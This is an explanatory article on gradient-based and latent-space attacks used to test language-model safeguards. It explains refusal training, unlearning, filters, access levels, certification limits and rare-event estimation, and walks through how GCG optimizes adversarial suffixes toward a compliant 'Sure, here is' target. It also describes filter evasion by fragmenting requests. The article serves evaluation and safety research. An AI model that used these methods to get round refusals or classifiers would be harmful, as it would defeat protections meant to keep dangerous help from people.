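# Gradient-based and latent-space attacks as worst-case tests of language model safeguards

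## How language models are safeguarded and what access to the weights adds

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access to the outputs. Because models learn from enormous amounts of text, they can pick up knowledge that would help someone make a weapon or break into a network. Developers therefore add safeguards, meaning any measures intended to stop a model from giving harmful help, whether trained into the model or built around it.

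Researchers test safeguards by attacking them. The most familiar method is a prompt attack, which changes only the text the model receives. Someone with access to the weights can also calculate which change to the input would make a harmful answer more likely, alter the model's internal state while it runs, or train it further. Many researchers argue that these attacks reveal more than prompt attacks do about a model's worst case, the most harmful behavior that any attack in a stated set can produce. Evaluating that argument requires knowing how a model turns a request into an answer and where safeguards act in that process.

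### From a request to an answer

A tokenizer first cuts a request such as "How do I pick a lock?" into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) gives an example in which the tokens "Hello", "world" and "!" become 7592, 2088 and 999. The numbers are only labels, so token 2089 need not be related to "world".

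The model then looks up each label in a table with one row for every vocabulary entry. The row is the token's embedding, the vector (list of numbers) that represents the token before the model's first layer. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) describes a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and embeddings of about 768 numbers each. Almost every point in that 768-dimensional space corresponds to no token, so someone who feeds vectors straight into the model can give it inputs that no typed text can produce.

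From here on the model keeps a running vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part moves information between positions. In a model that writes from left to right, each position can draw on itself and earlier positions, so the vector at the final question mark can carry information about "pick" and "lock". The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. An activation is any vector computed inside the model at a given layer and position. In the residual stream, these vectors have hundreds of numbers in small models and, according to Elhage and colleagues, can have tens of thousands in large ones.

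Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. This is also true of a vector that an experimenter adds at a middle layer, which is why interventions on activations can affect the model's answer.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix to give every vocabulary entry a score, or logit (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results to give probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. A refusal is generated in the same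 way as any other answer, and it starts because "Sorry" received more probability than "Sure" at the first position.

### Loss and gradients

Steering a model toward a chosen answer requires a measure of how far the model is from producing it, called the loss. The loss on a single target token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it, so it is zero if the model is certain of the token and larger the less likely the token is. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so the loss on the answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

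The gradient gives, for each adjustable number, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Moving all the numbers a little in the direction opposite to the gradient lowers the loss, which makes the wanted answer more likely. Software computes the whole gradient in one backward pass, from the output through the layers to the input, by applying the chain rule of calculus repeatedly.

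Suppose a toy model's final vector has only two numbers, (1, 3), which are the scores for "Sure" and "Sorry". Softmax gives "Sure" a probability of 12% and "Sorry" 88%. The loss on "Sure" is 2.13, and its gradient with respect to the vector is (−0.88, 0.88). Subtracting half the gradient moves the vector to (1.44, 2.56), which raises the probability of "Sure" to 25% and lowers the loss to 1.40. Two more steps of the same kind bring "Sure" to 56%, so the model is now more likely to start answering than to refuse.

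Training adjusts the model's weights, but an attacker can leave them unchanged and compute gradients with respect to the embeddings or activations instead. Ferrando and colleagues describe the gradient at the input as a measure of how sensitive a prediction is to each input element. Researchers who study models use this gradient to find out which words mattered, while attackers use it for a different purpose.

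A gradient is accurate only near the point where it is computed, so a large step can overshoot. Small steps are also a problem in text. An attack can make a pixel slightly brighter, but tokens are discrete, so a small step away from a token's embedding nearly always lands at a point that corresponds to no token. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give this as the reason gradient attacks are harder to carry out on language models than on image classifiers.

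### Safeguards in the weights and around them

After its first round of training, a language model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Refusal training changes this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. One common technique, direct preference optimization, uses pairs of answers to the same question and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used this technique in a small example of refusal training in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. For questions about hazardous topics, they set one of 80 stock refusals as the preferred answer and the correct answer as the rejected one. For harmless questions, they preferred the correct answer. This procedure targets the model's outputs without targeting what the model has learned.

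Newer training relies less on teaching a model either to help fully or to refuse outright. OpenAI writes in its GPT-5 system card that this approach works well against openly malicious prompts but can be brittle when a prompt hides its purpose. The company moved to "safe-completions", a form of training that rewards the most helpful answer whose content is still safe.

Unlearning is more ambitious. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines its goal as a model that no longer exhibits or retains the knowledge in a chosen body of text but performs as well as before on everything else. Developers supply a "forget" set and usually a "retain" set of material to preserve. The most direct method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step to increase the loss on the forget set.

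It is hard to tell from a model's answers whether unlearning has worked, because a model that scores poorly on a hazardous topic may still have the knowledge in its weights, where it is merely hard to reach. Łucki and colleagues tested a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts the residual stream when a hazardous topic comes up. Its accuracy on 1,273 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology fell from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But their refusal-trained model scored 27.9% on the same biology questions, even though its training had targeted only its answers. Its general-knowledge score dropped further, to 49.7%.

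Filters work outside the model. An input filter examines the prompt and an output filter examines the reply, and either can block the exchange. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the company's filters as smaller, separate AI systems. When one flags a biology request, the request goes to a less capable model. Such filters miss some harmful content and flag some harmless content, and Anthropic at first set its biology filter so broadly that it blocked almost all biology questions.

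Checking the prompt and reply separately can miss attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers scattered fragments of a request through innocent-looking text, or had the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, so that neither the prompt nor the reply looked dangerous by itself. The paper's remedy is an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with its prompt. To save compute, the production system screens all traffic with a linear probe and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stage that uses more compute. The probe is a safeguard added to the model, but it depends on the model's internals because it takes a weighted sum of the model's activations and converts it into a probability of harm.

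Some safeguards are trained into a model's weights, while others are added around them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable, for general release, has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity; Mythos, for vetted users, has looser ones. Anyone who obtained the weights could run them without any filter, but the effects of refusal training and unlearning would remain because they are part of the weights.

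Developers of closed models usually combine these measures, which the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection of misuse. For an earlier model, OpenAI had also added classifiers that read activations. An attack that defeats a model's trained refusals may still fail against the full product, so a test result means little unless the tester states which layers were active.

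### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues take their terms for levels of access from software testing. Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and see outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares this to ordinary use of ChatGPT. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities behind each sampled token. White-box access is full access, so the tester can read and compute with the model's weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune the model.

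"De facto" white-box access falls between grey-box and white-box access. The tester can run any computation on the model indirectly but cannot copy the weights, which stay on the developer's servers. In one proposed arrangement, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and then run them on the real one. The interface must be designed carefully because some outputs that seem harmless can reveal the weights. For instance, the product of the weights and the activations feeding into them may be enough to reconstruct the weights.

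The table follows their account of what each level permits, with a short description of each technique.

| Technique | What the tester does | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets | Sends a fixed list of requests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manual attacks | Writes adversarial prompts by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transfer-based attacks | Finds a prompt using another model's weights, then tries it on the target | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
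| Gradient-free attacks | Searches for prompts automatically, without gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probability-guided attacks | Steers the search by the target's token probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient-based attacks | Uses the target's gradients to choose changes to the input | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hybrid attacks | Starts one method, such as a gradient search, from another's result | No | No | Yes | Yes |
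| Latent-space attacks | Changes the model's internal vectors directly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the weights further | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copying the weights | Takes the model away | No | No | No | Yes |

A prompt attack can appear in several of these rows. An adversarial suffix, a string appended to a request to make the model comply, is ordinary text, but finding it may have required gradients. Latent-space attacks and fine-tuning cannot be carried out through a prompt alone. Researchers call attacks that alter activations or weights "model tampering". Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access to code, training data and internal documents, which does not permit any of these attacks but helps a tester choose among them.

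The definitions of black-box and white-box are stable, and *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) still uses much the same ones. "Grey-box" is used inconsistently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, which the table above does not. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the word for an investigator who has a deployed system's logs and prompts but cannot see the model's internals. A reader who meets the term should look for a list of what the tester could read and change.

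Testers with the same depth of access can face different safeguards. Charnock and colleagues' definition of black-box access includes cases where the tester can switch off the filters or query a "helpful-only" model, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests. Such a tester sees only text, yet learns things about the model's abilities that an ordinary customer could not.

### Scoring an attack

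The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which an attack gets a response judged harmful. The rate depends on which requests are tested and how many tries each one gets. An attack with a 5% chance of success on each try has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries.

Reading thousands of responses by hand is slow, so researchers generally use a judge, a second language model with grading instructions, to decide which ones count as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues have language models write a rubric for each target question and then check a response against it several times. They count the response as harmful if it meets at least half as many criteria as the answer of a model without safeguards, so if that answer met 12 criteria, the response would need to meet at least 6.

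A threshold of this kind is stricter than checking whether the model refused, because an attack can make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 with two attacks that fragment requests and disguise outputs, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. A model in that state may comply and still be of little use to the attacker, so the share of requests it doesn't refuse should not be treated as the attack success rate. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these rates don't measure how much harm the unrefused answers could do.

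Some tests don't use a judge. Łucki and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, took the option from A to D with the highest probability as the model's answer, and compared it with the correct answer. This method detects knowledge even when the model would have refused in conversation, but it requires access to those probabilities and measures factual knowledge, not willingness to help.

Tests with human attackers need a different measure, because people put different amounts of effort into attacking different systems. Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions, and divided by the number of queries sent. Separate input and output filters had 13 in 695,000 queries; the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. One more discovery would have raised the second rate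 by half. Any mistakes the judge makes also affect these numbers.

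## What a worst-case test can and cannot establish

A worst case depends on which attacks count. Let A be a set of attacks, such as all prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, and let h(a) be the harm that attack a produces, for instance the probability that the model replies with usable instructions for something dangerous. The worst case over A is

W(A) = the largest h(a) for any attack a in A

The same model might have a worst case of 0.1 over plain questions, 0.6 over all prompts and 1 over attacks that include fine-tuning. Two testers can report different worst cases for the same model and both be right, as long as each says which attacks are included. To know W(A), the worst case over a set of attacks A, exactly, a tester would have to try every attack in A or prove a result that covers all of them. Most testers search for strong attacks instead.

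### Successful and failed attacks

Any attack in the set gives a lower bound on the worst case. If a prompt in the set elicits harmful instructions in 40% of tries, then W(A) is at least about 0.4, regardless of how the tester found the prompt.

A failed search gives no upper bound on the worst-case score. If a tester tries a million prompts and the highest score is 0.05, the worst case is at least 0.05, but an untried prompt could still score 0.9. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls it invalid to infer that a model is robust because an attack failed, since robustness is a claim about every input and a search covers only some of them. Testers cannot try every prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe.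 A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^94 such strings.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, shows that an attack success rate estimates a system's vulnerability only to a fixed family of attacks. If those attacks succeed on 20% of requests, 80% is at best an upper limit on the model's robustness, and a better attack could lower that limit.

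Random sampling can put an upper bound on how common failures are. If a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from some population and none of them causes harm, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 prompts in that population would. This doesn't limit how much harm the worst prompt could cause, and an attacker has no reason to choose prompts at random.

Examples of a model's behavior may not be enough to establish what it does on all other inputs, even if the model is very small. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) proves this for idealized transformers with a yes-or-no output. Some functions that can be certified with a modest number of examples can take exponentially many if the model might have just one more attention head (one of the units that compute attention in parallel) and slightly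 wider vectors.

### Enlarging the set of attacks

Mathematicians often replace a set that is hard to search with a larger one that is easier to search, a step called relaxation. Every prompt corresponds to a sequence of embeddings, so a tester can replace the set P of all prompts with the set V of all sequences of input vectors, whether or not they match any text. V is easier to search because a gradient step in V always lands on another valid point. V also contains everything in P, so its highest score, W(V), is at least as high as W(P). If someone could prove that W(V) was at most 0.2, no prompt could score above 0.2.

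An attack that searches over sequences of vectors does not put an upper bound on the score that either vectors or prompts can reach, because the search may miss the highest-scoring sequence. Suppose the best prompt would score 0.6, the best sequence of vectors would score 0.9, and a gradient search gets stuck at 0.4. Even though vectors are more powerful than prompts, a tester can't conclude from this result that prompts score at most 0.4. The result also isn't evidence that a working prompt exists, because the vectors may not correspond to any text. If the search had reached 0.8, it would have found a failure that no prompt in this example could reproduce.

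A further difficulty with activation attacks is that the changes a tester allows may not include all those a prompt can produce. If the tester allows only small changes to the activations from a plain request, a model might refuse under every permitted change and still comply with a long role-play prompt, which could move the activations much further. If there is no limit, every model fails, because someone who can write any vector into the last layer can give "Sure" nearly all the probability. The size limit largely determines what the test means, and no particular size obviously corresponds to what a prompt can do.

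### Certification

Certification replaces an attack's search with a proof. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) defines a certificate as a number that is never below the true maximum and that comes from a procedure valid for every instance. In the example above, a certificate of 0.95 for V would bound both maxima, 0.9 and 0.6, but it might be too loose to use. If the tester's limit were 0.7, the model would fail the check even though its worst prompt scores only 0.6. Ataei notes that without a guarantee on how loose a certificate is, nobody can tell whether a bad result reflects a fragile model or a weak method.

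The looseness comes from approximations inside the network. Attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose two such numbers, x and y, each lie between 0 and 1. To bound their product with little computation, a verifier uses a flat surface that always lies on or above it. The surface x works because xy is never more than x, but when x is 1 and y is 0, the bound is 1 and the true product is 0. The surface y is exact at that point but equally loose when x is 0 and y is 1. The smaller of x and y is a tighter bound than either alone, but it isn't flat, and passing such surfaces through many layers quickly becomes unmanageable.

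Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, get around this by expressing the combined bound with ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and already has good flat bounds. Their method gave tighter results than the previous best on most of 1,400 verification tasks. Each task was to check whether a sentiment classifier would keep its label if the vectors of chosen words moved by less than a set distance. The ten models were small, and the researchers describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

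Ataei certifies individual attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model. Each certificate limits how much one head can change a quantity such as the difference between two tokens' scores. Finding a head's exact worst case is NP-hard, even with two tokens, when the attacker can vary both the query token and the tokens it attends to. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. With the query token fixed, or with a finite list of allowed word substitutions, the exact answer is quick to compute. On all 144 heads, Ataei's certificates were tighter than those of a standard method, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. A certificate that no prompt can extract instructions for a nerve agent would have to cover all heads and layers over hundreds of generated tokens, and it would need a mathematical definition of harmful text.

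Another approach certifies a defense wrapped around the model. For images, randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a vote. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that this doesn't carry over directly, because continuous noise has no clear meaning for discrete text, and proposes a substitute for text. An earlier defense, SmoothLLM, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and goes with the majority of the outcomes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formula for its guarantee. If each of N altered copies independently has a probability α of not jailbreaking the model, the defense holds with probability

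Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

If each altered copy of an attack prompt fails independently with probability α, the chance that most of five copies fail is 94% when α = 0.8 but only 32% when α = 0.4. Majority voting therefore helps the defense when altered copies usually fail and hurts it when they usually still work.

To calculate α, the proof assumes that an adversarial suffix stops working whenever k or more of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice. The success of real attacks declined exponentially as more characters changed, rather than dropping abruptly to zero. The paper instead assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes. This is more realistic, but the guarantee still depends on how attacks behave, and it does not cover an attacker who finds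 a prompt that still works after such changes.

### The argument for white-box tests

Since nobody can certify a large language model against harmful answers, testers have to choose between kinds of search. Casper and colleagues argue that access to the weights allows better ones. Their argument has four premises:

1. Gradients find stronger attacks than searches that don't use them.
2. Attacks on a model's internal activations reach failures that searches over prompts miss.
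3. Resistance to internal attacks supports confidence that the model will resist prompts too.
4. All this holds even for a system that its users can reach only as a black box.

Each of these claims needs its own empirical evidence. Gradients are most clearly superior for attacking image classifiers, where white-box attacks dominate. For language models, Casper and colleagues cite attacks that researchers found using open models and then transferred to GPT-4 and Claude 2. They also acknowledge that some black-box methods are competitive, and that people wrote some of the most effective prompts or guided the search for them.

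Proponents of internal attacks expect them to find failures that prompt searches are likely to miss, such as deception and backdoors (hidden behaviors that a specific trigger sets off). Their reasoning is that models represent concepts more abstractly in their inner layers, so one shift there might have the same effect as a long and unlikely series of words. This is plausible, but the shift might also produce an internal state that no text can produce, so a failure found this way may not be one that a prompt could cause.

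For worst-case testing, the most important claim is that a model that resists internal attacks will also resist prompts. This would follow logically if testers knew the worst behavior any internal attack could produce, but they know only the worst their searches found. They can therefore claim only that models that withstand the internal attacks tried so far also tend to withstand prompts. The supporting studies that Casper and colleagues cite are about vision models. Those results may not carry over to language, because images and activations are continuous while text is discrete.

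Che and colleagues argue for internal attacks by comparing them to the way engineers design buildings to bear several times the load they expect in use. Testing language models with attacks that go beyond prompts is meant to provide a similar margin, which would cover prompts that no tester has thought of.

The analogy with load testing works best if attacks can be ranked on a single scale, as loads can. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five, but a model that resists fine-tuning may still comply with a disguised harmful request. Che and colleagues recognize that tampering and prompts may exploit different mechanisms. All the models in their experiments also derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. An engineer knows that the full load was on the beam, whereas a tester whose attack fails may have missed one that would have worked. A floor that collapses under a hundred times its intended load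 may still be safe in normal use. Similarly, if every model fails a tampering test, the test cannot show which would be safest when users can reach it only through a company's servers.

### The case for black-box testing

Cen and Alur ask what minimum access an auditor needs. They consider the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture and the trained model. The same data, procedure or architecture can produce models that behave differently, so only the trained model shows what a system will do. They conclude that auditors should always have at least black-box access to it.

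Proponents of black-box testing argue that whatever an auditor observes through queries is definitely behavior of the system being tested. They add that the developer doesn't have to reveal trade secrets and that the same test still works if the architecture changes. Most importantly for safeguards, a black-box test examines the product as deployed, including filters that might block every harmful answer that a latent perturbation gets from the weights alone.

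The test shows only how the system handled the queries that the auditor sent. Casper and colleagues note that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about other inputs without further assumptions. They add that a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw.

Cen and Alur say that auditors may need more than queries, such as token probabilities or access to a related open model. Their main case study is a New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring software. These audits compare average outcomes for groups of applicants, which queries can measure well. An average is little help in determining whether a successful attack exists, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

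### Whether a failure exists, how often it occurs and what it costs to find

A successful attack shows that a failure exists but, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out, not how often it occurs. One model might always give a harmful answer when a particular 30-token string follows a request. Ordinary users will almost certainly never type that string, and how hard it is to find may depend on whether the attacker can compute gradients. Another model might answer a plainly worded harmful request once in 10,000 tries. Anyone could find this failure by asking repeatedly.

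How often a failure occurs matters because people use these models so much. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure that affected one message in a million would happen about 2,500 times a day.

Tests that collect one answer per request can miss such failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They first generated a single answer to each request by choosing the most probable token at each step, then sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

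| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These increases are very large, but the last column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. A judge that flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag about 63% of requests at least once, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

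Sampling 10,000 answers to every request also takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues need fewer samples because they use importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered model that produces harmful answers more often, then weights them to correct for the alteration. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.2 in the altered one. In 500 samples from the altered model, it appears about 100 times. Each appearance counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the probability in the original model. The researchers made their altered models by steering activations away from refusal, and they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with direct sampling. They used white-box access to measure how the unaltered model responds to ordinary text.

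The method can underestimate the probability of harm if the altered model rarely gives some kind of harmful answer that the original does give, because most runs will miss that kind of answer. Yang and colleagues, who alter the weights instead of the activations, built monitoring for this problem into their training. They tested their method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2 small, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average. The largest model they tested had 2.6 billion parameters.

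Liu, Didier and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer without altering the model. Their method starts many answers at once with equal weights, and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished answers by the model's internal activations. It thins out crowded groups and copies answers in sparse ones, dividing each answer's weight among its copies. For example, it could replace an answer of weight 0.01 with ten copies of weight 0.001 and let each continue differently. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that end up harmful. It is correct on average however the groups are chosen, although bad grouping makes it noisier.

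All three of these methods estimate the risk for a given prompt, and the risk for other prompts may be quite different. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the highest risk in a large batch of prompts from a small batch. They estimate how likely each prompt in the small batch is to elicit the behavior, fit a line to the ten highest values on a suitable scale, and extend it to the larger batch size. When they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt, so the highest risk it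 forecasts for a batch may be lower than the highest risk for any possible prompt.

A measured failure rate depends on the source of the prompts as well as the model, and changing the source can change the result greatly. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often prompts cause models to produce at least 20,000 tokens. With prompts that were mostly gibberish, the estimated risk was about 40 times lower for Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for GPT-5.4. With more natural prompts, the two estimates were within a factor of 1.6 of each other.

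Activations can help with estimates over many prompts, but relaxation again raises the problem that the activations tested may not match those real inputs produce. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied how often random inputs make a small transformer choose a particular token, for probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9. Methods that search over text often found no such input and returned an estimate of zero. Sampling activations reduced this problem, but it required a statistical model of the activations real inputs produce, and errors in that model bias the estimate. Which method did best depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized. If missing a real danger was treated as much worse than a false alarm, a method that tended to overestimate could do better.

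The failure rate also sets an upper limit on the average number of tries an attacker needs. If a safeguard fails on a prompt with probability p on each independent try, an attacker who simply repeats the prompt needs 1/p tries on average, and a cleverer search may need fewer. A failure that takes a million tries may be out of reach for a customer whose account the company would suspend after a hundred, but someone running the same weights at home can keep trying overnight.

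## Adversarial suffixes found with gradients

Someone with a model's weights can compute a gradient that estimates which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known attack of this kind, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG searches for an adversarial suffix, which is text added to the end of a prompt, so researchers can compare its results directly with prompts that people write or other programs find. These comparisons test the first premise of the argument for white-box testing, that gradients find stronger attacks than searches that don't use them.

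### Why text resists gradients

Because tokens are discrete, a small step along the gradient nearly always ends at a point that matches no token. Replacing one token with another is a large jump, and the loss may rise and fall several times between them, so the gradient at "cat" can be a poor predictor of the loss at "dog".

An attack chooses a suffix as tokens but has to send it as text, which the tokenizer may split differently. For example, if a search picks the tokens "th" and "e" in a row, they form the text "the", which the tokenizer reads as a single token with its own embedding. The model then receives an input that the search never tested. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) discard every candidate that changes when they convert it to text and back to tokens.

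### How GCG finds a suffix

GCG uses the gradient only to suggest changes, then runs the model to see which of them work.

The attacker first chooses a target, the opening words of an answer that complies. For "How do I pick a lock?" the target could be "Sure, here is how to pick a lock". The loss is

L = −log P(target | request + suffix)

The attacker doesn't need to write the rest of the answer, because a model that has begun to comply will usually continue. Zou and colleagues make the target response repeat the request, because "Sure" alone would also be likely if the suffix were an instruction to forget the question and tell a joke.

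GCG then computes a gradient at each position in the suffix. It represents the current token as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every token in the vocabulary and is zero everywhere except for a one at the current token. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's embedding, so the chain rule can carry the gradient back one step further, from the embedding to the one-hot entries. The gradient for the entry of token v is

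g(v) = (embedding of v) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Replacing token u with token v should change the loss by about g(v) − g(u). One backward pass gives this estimate for every possible swap, of which there are about a million for a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 50,000.

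In the standard setting, GCG shortlists the 256 most promising tokens at each position and draws 512 swaps at random from the shortlists. It runs the model on each resulting suffix to get the exact loss, keeps the suffix with the lowest loss, and repeats the process from that suffix.

The estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, the suffix has "!" at some position, and the loss is 2.00, so the target has a probability of 13.5%.

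| Token | g(v) | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ! (current) | 0.3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| maple | −0.6 | 1.10 | 2.30 |
| render | −0.2 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| seven | 0.1 | 1.80 | 1.40 |

An attack that used only the gradient would choose "maple" and make the target less likely. If GCG shortlists two tokens, it tests "maple" and "render" and chooses "render", which has the lower true loss and raises the target's probability to 20.2%. It doesn't test "seven", which would have raised the probability to 24.7%. Exact scoring lets GCG reject bad swaps on the shortlist, but it can't identify good swaps that the gradient ranked too low to be included.

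This testing takes a lot of computation. With 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, GCG evaluates the model 256,000 times to find one 20-token suffix. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reports that each step took more than 80 seconds on two A100 data-center chips, so a full run took about 12 hours.

### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on AdvBench, their own collection of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests. In the harder test, the attack had to make a model output a given string exactly. GCG succeeded for 88 of 100 strings on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and for 57 on Llama-2-7B-Chat. An older method, AutoPrompt, succeeded for 25 and 3. AutoPrompt uses the same gradient estimate but picks one position before searching for a token to swap in, whereas GCG searches across all positions at once. PEZ and GBDA, which treat tokens as continuous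 quantities during the search, produced no exact matches. All four methods had access to gradients, so the large differences in their results came from how they used the gradients.

A separate suffix for each harmful request worked 99% of the time on Vicuna and 56% on Llama-2. The researchers also looked for a universal suffix, meant to work on any request. They summed the losses and gradients for up to 25 requests, adding a new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. This suffix worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna and 84% to Llama-2. On Llama-2, it did better than the suffixes GCG had fitted to individual requests. In many of the individual failures, the search probably missed a suffix that would have worked, since such suffixes seem to have been common.

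Early GCG studies scored attacks crudely. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which follows the original GCG paper's method, counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list that includes "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "not legal". This method would count gibberish as a successful attack, and would count an attack as failed if the model gave full instructions but added that the activity was "not legal".

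### What later methods changed

GCG has many successors. *Claudini* (2026) compares 33 attack methods published between 2019 and 2026, most of which use gradients. Some improve how GCG chooses candidates. MAC averages gradients over several steps so that one misleading estimate matters less, and Probe Sampling uses a second, smaller model to speed up the search. Others, such as ADC, search over weighted mixtures of tokens and gradually push each mixture toward a single token. REINFORCE-GCG uses a judge to score the model's complete answers instead of forcing fixed opening words, which avoids rewarding a suffix that gets "Sure" followed by a refusal.

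*Claudini* gives each method 10^17 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic on a chip) to find a 15-token input that makes a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. Averaged over five models, GCG's final loss was 4.43 and its best published successor's was 3.23. Tuning GCG's settings automatically, without changing the algorithm, lowered its loss to 3.26. A tester who runs GCG with its default settings may therefore get a weaker attack than the algorithm can produce.

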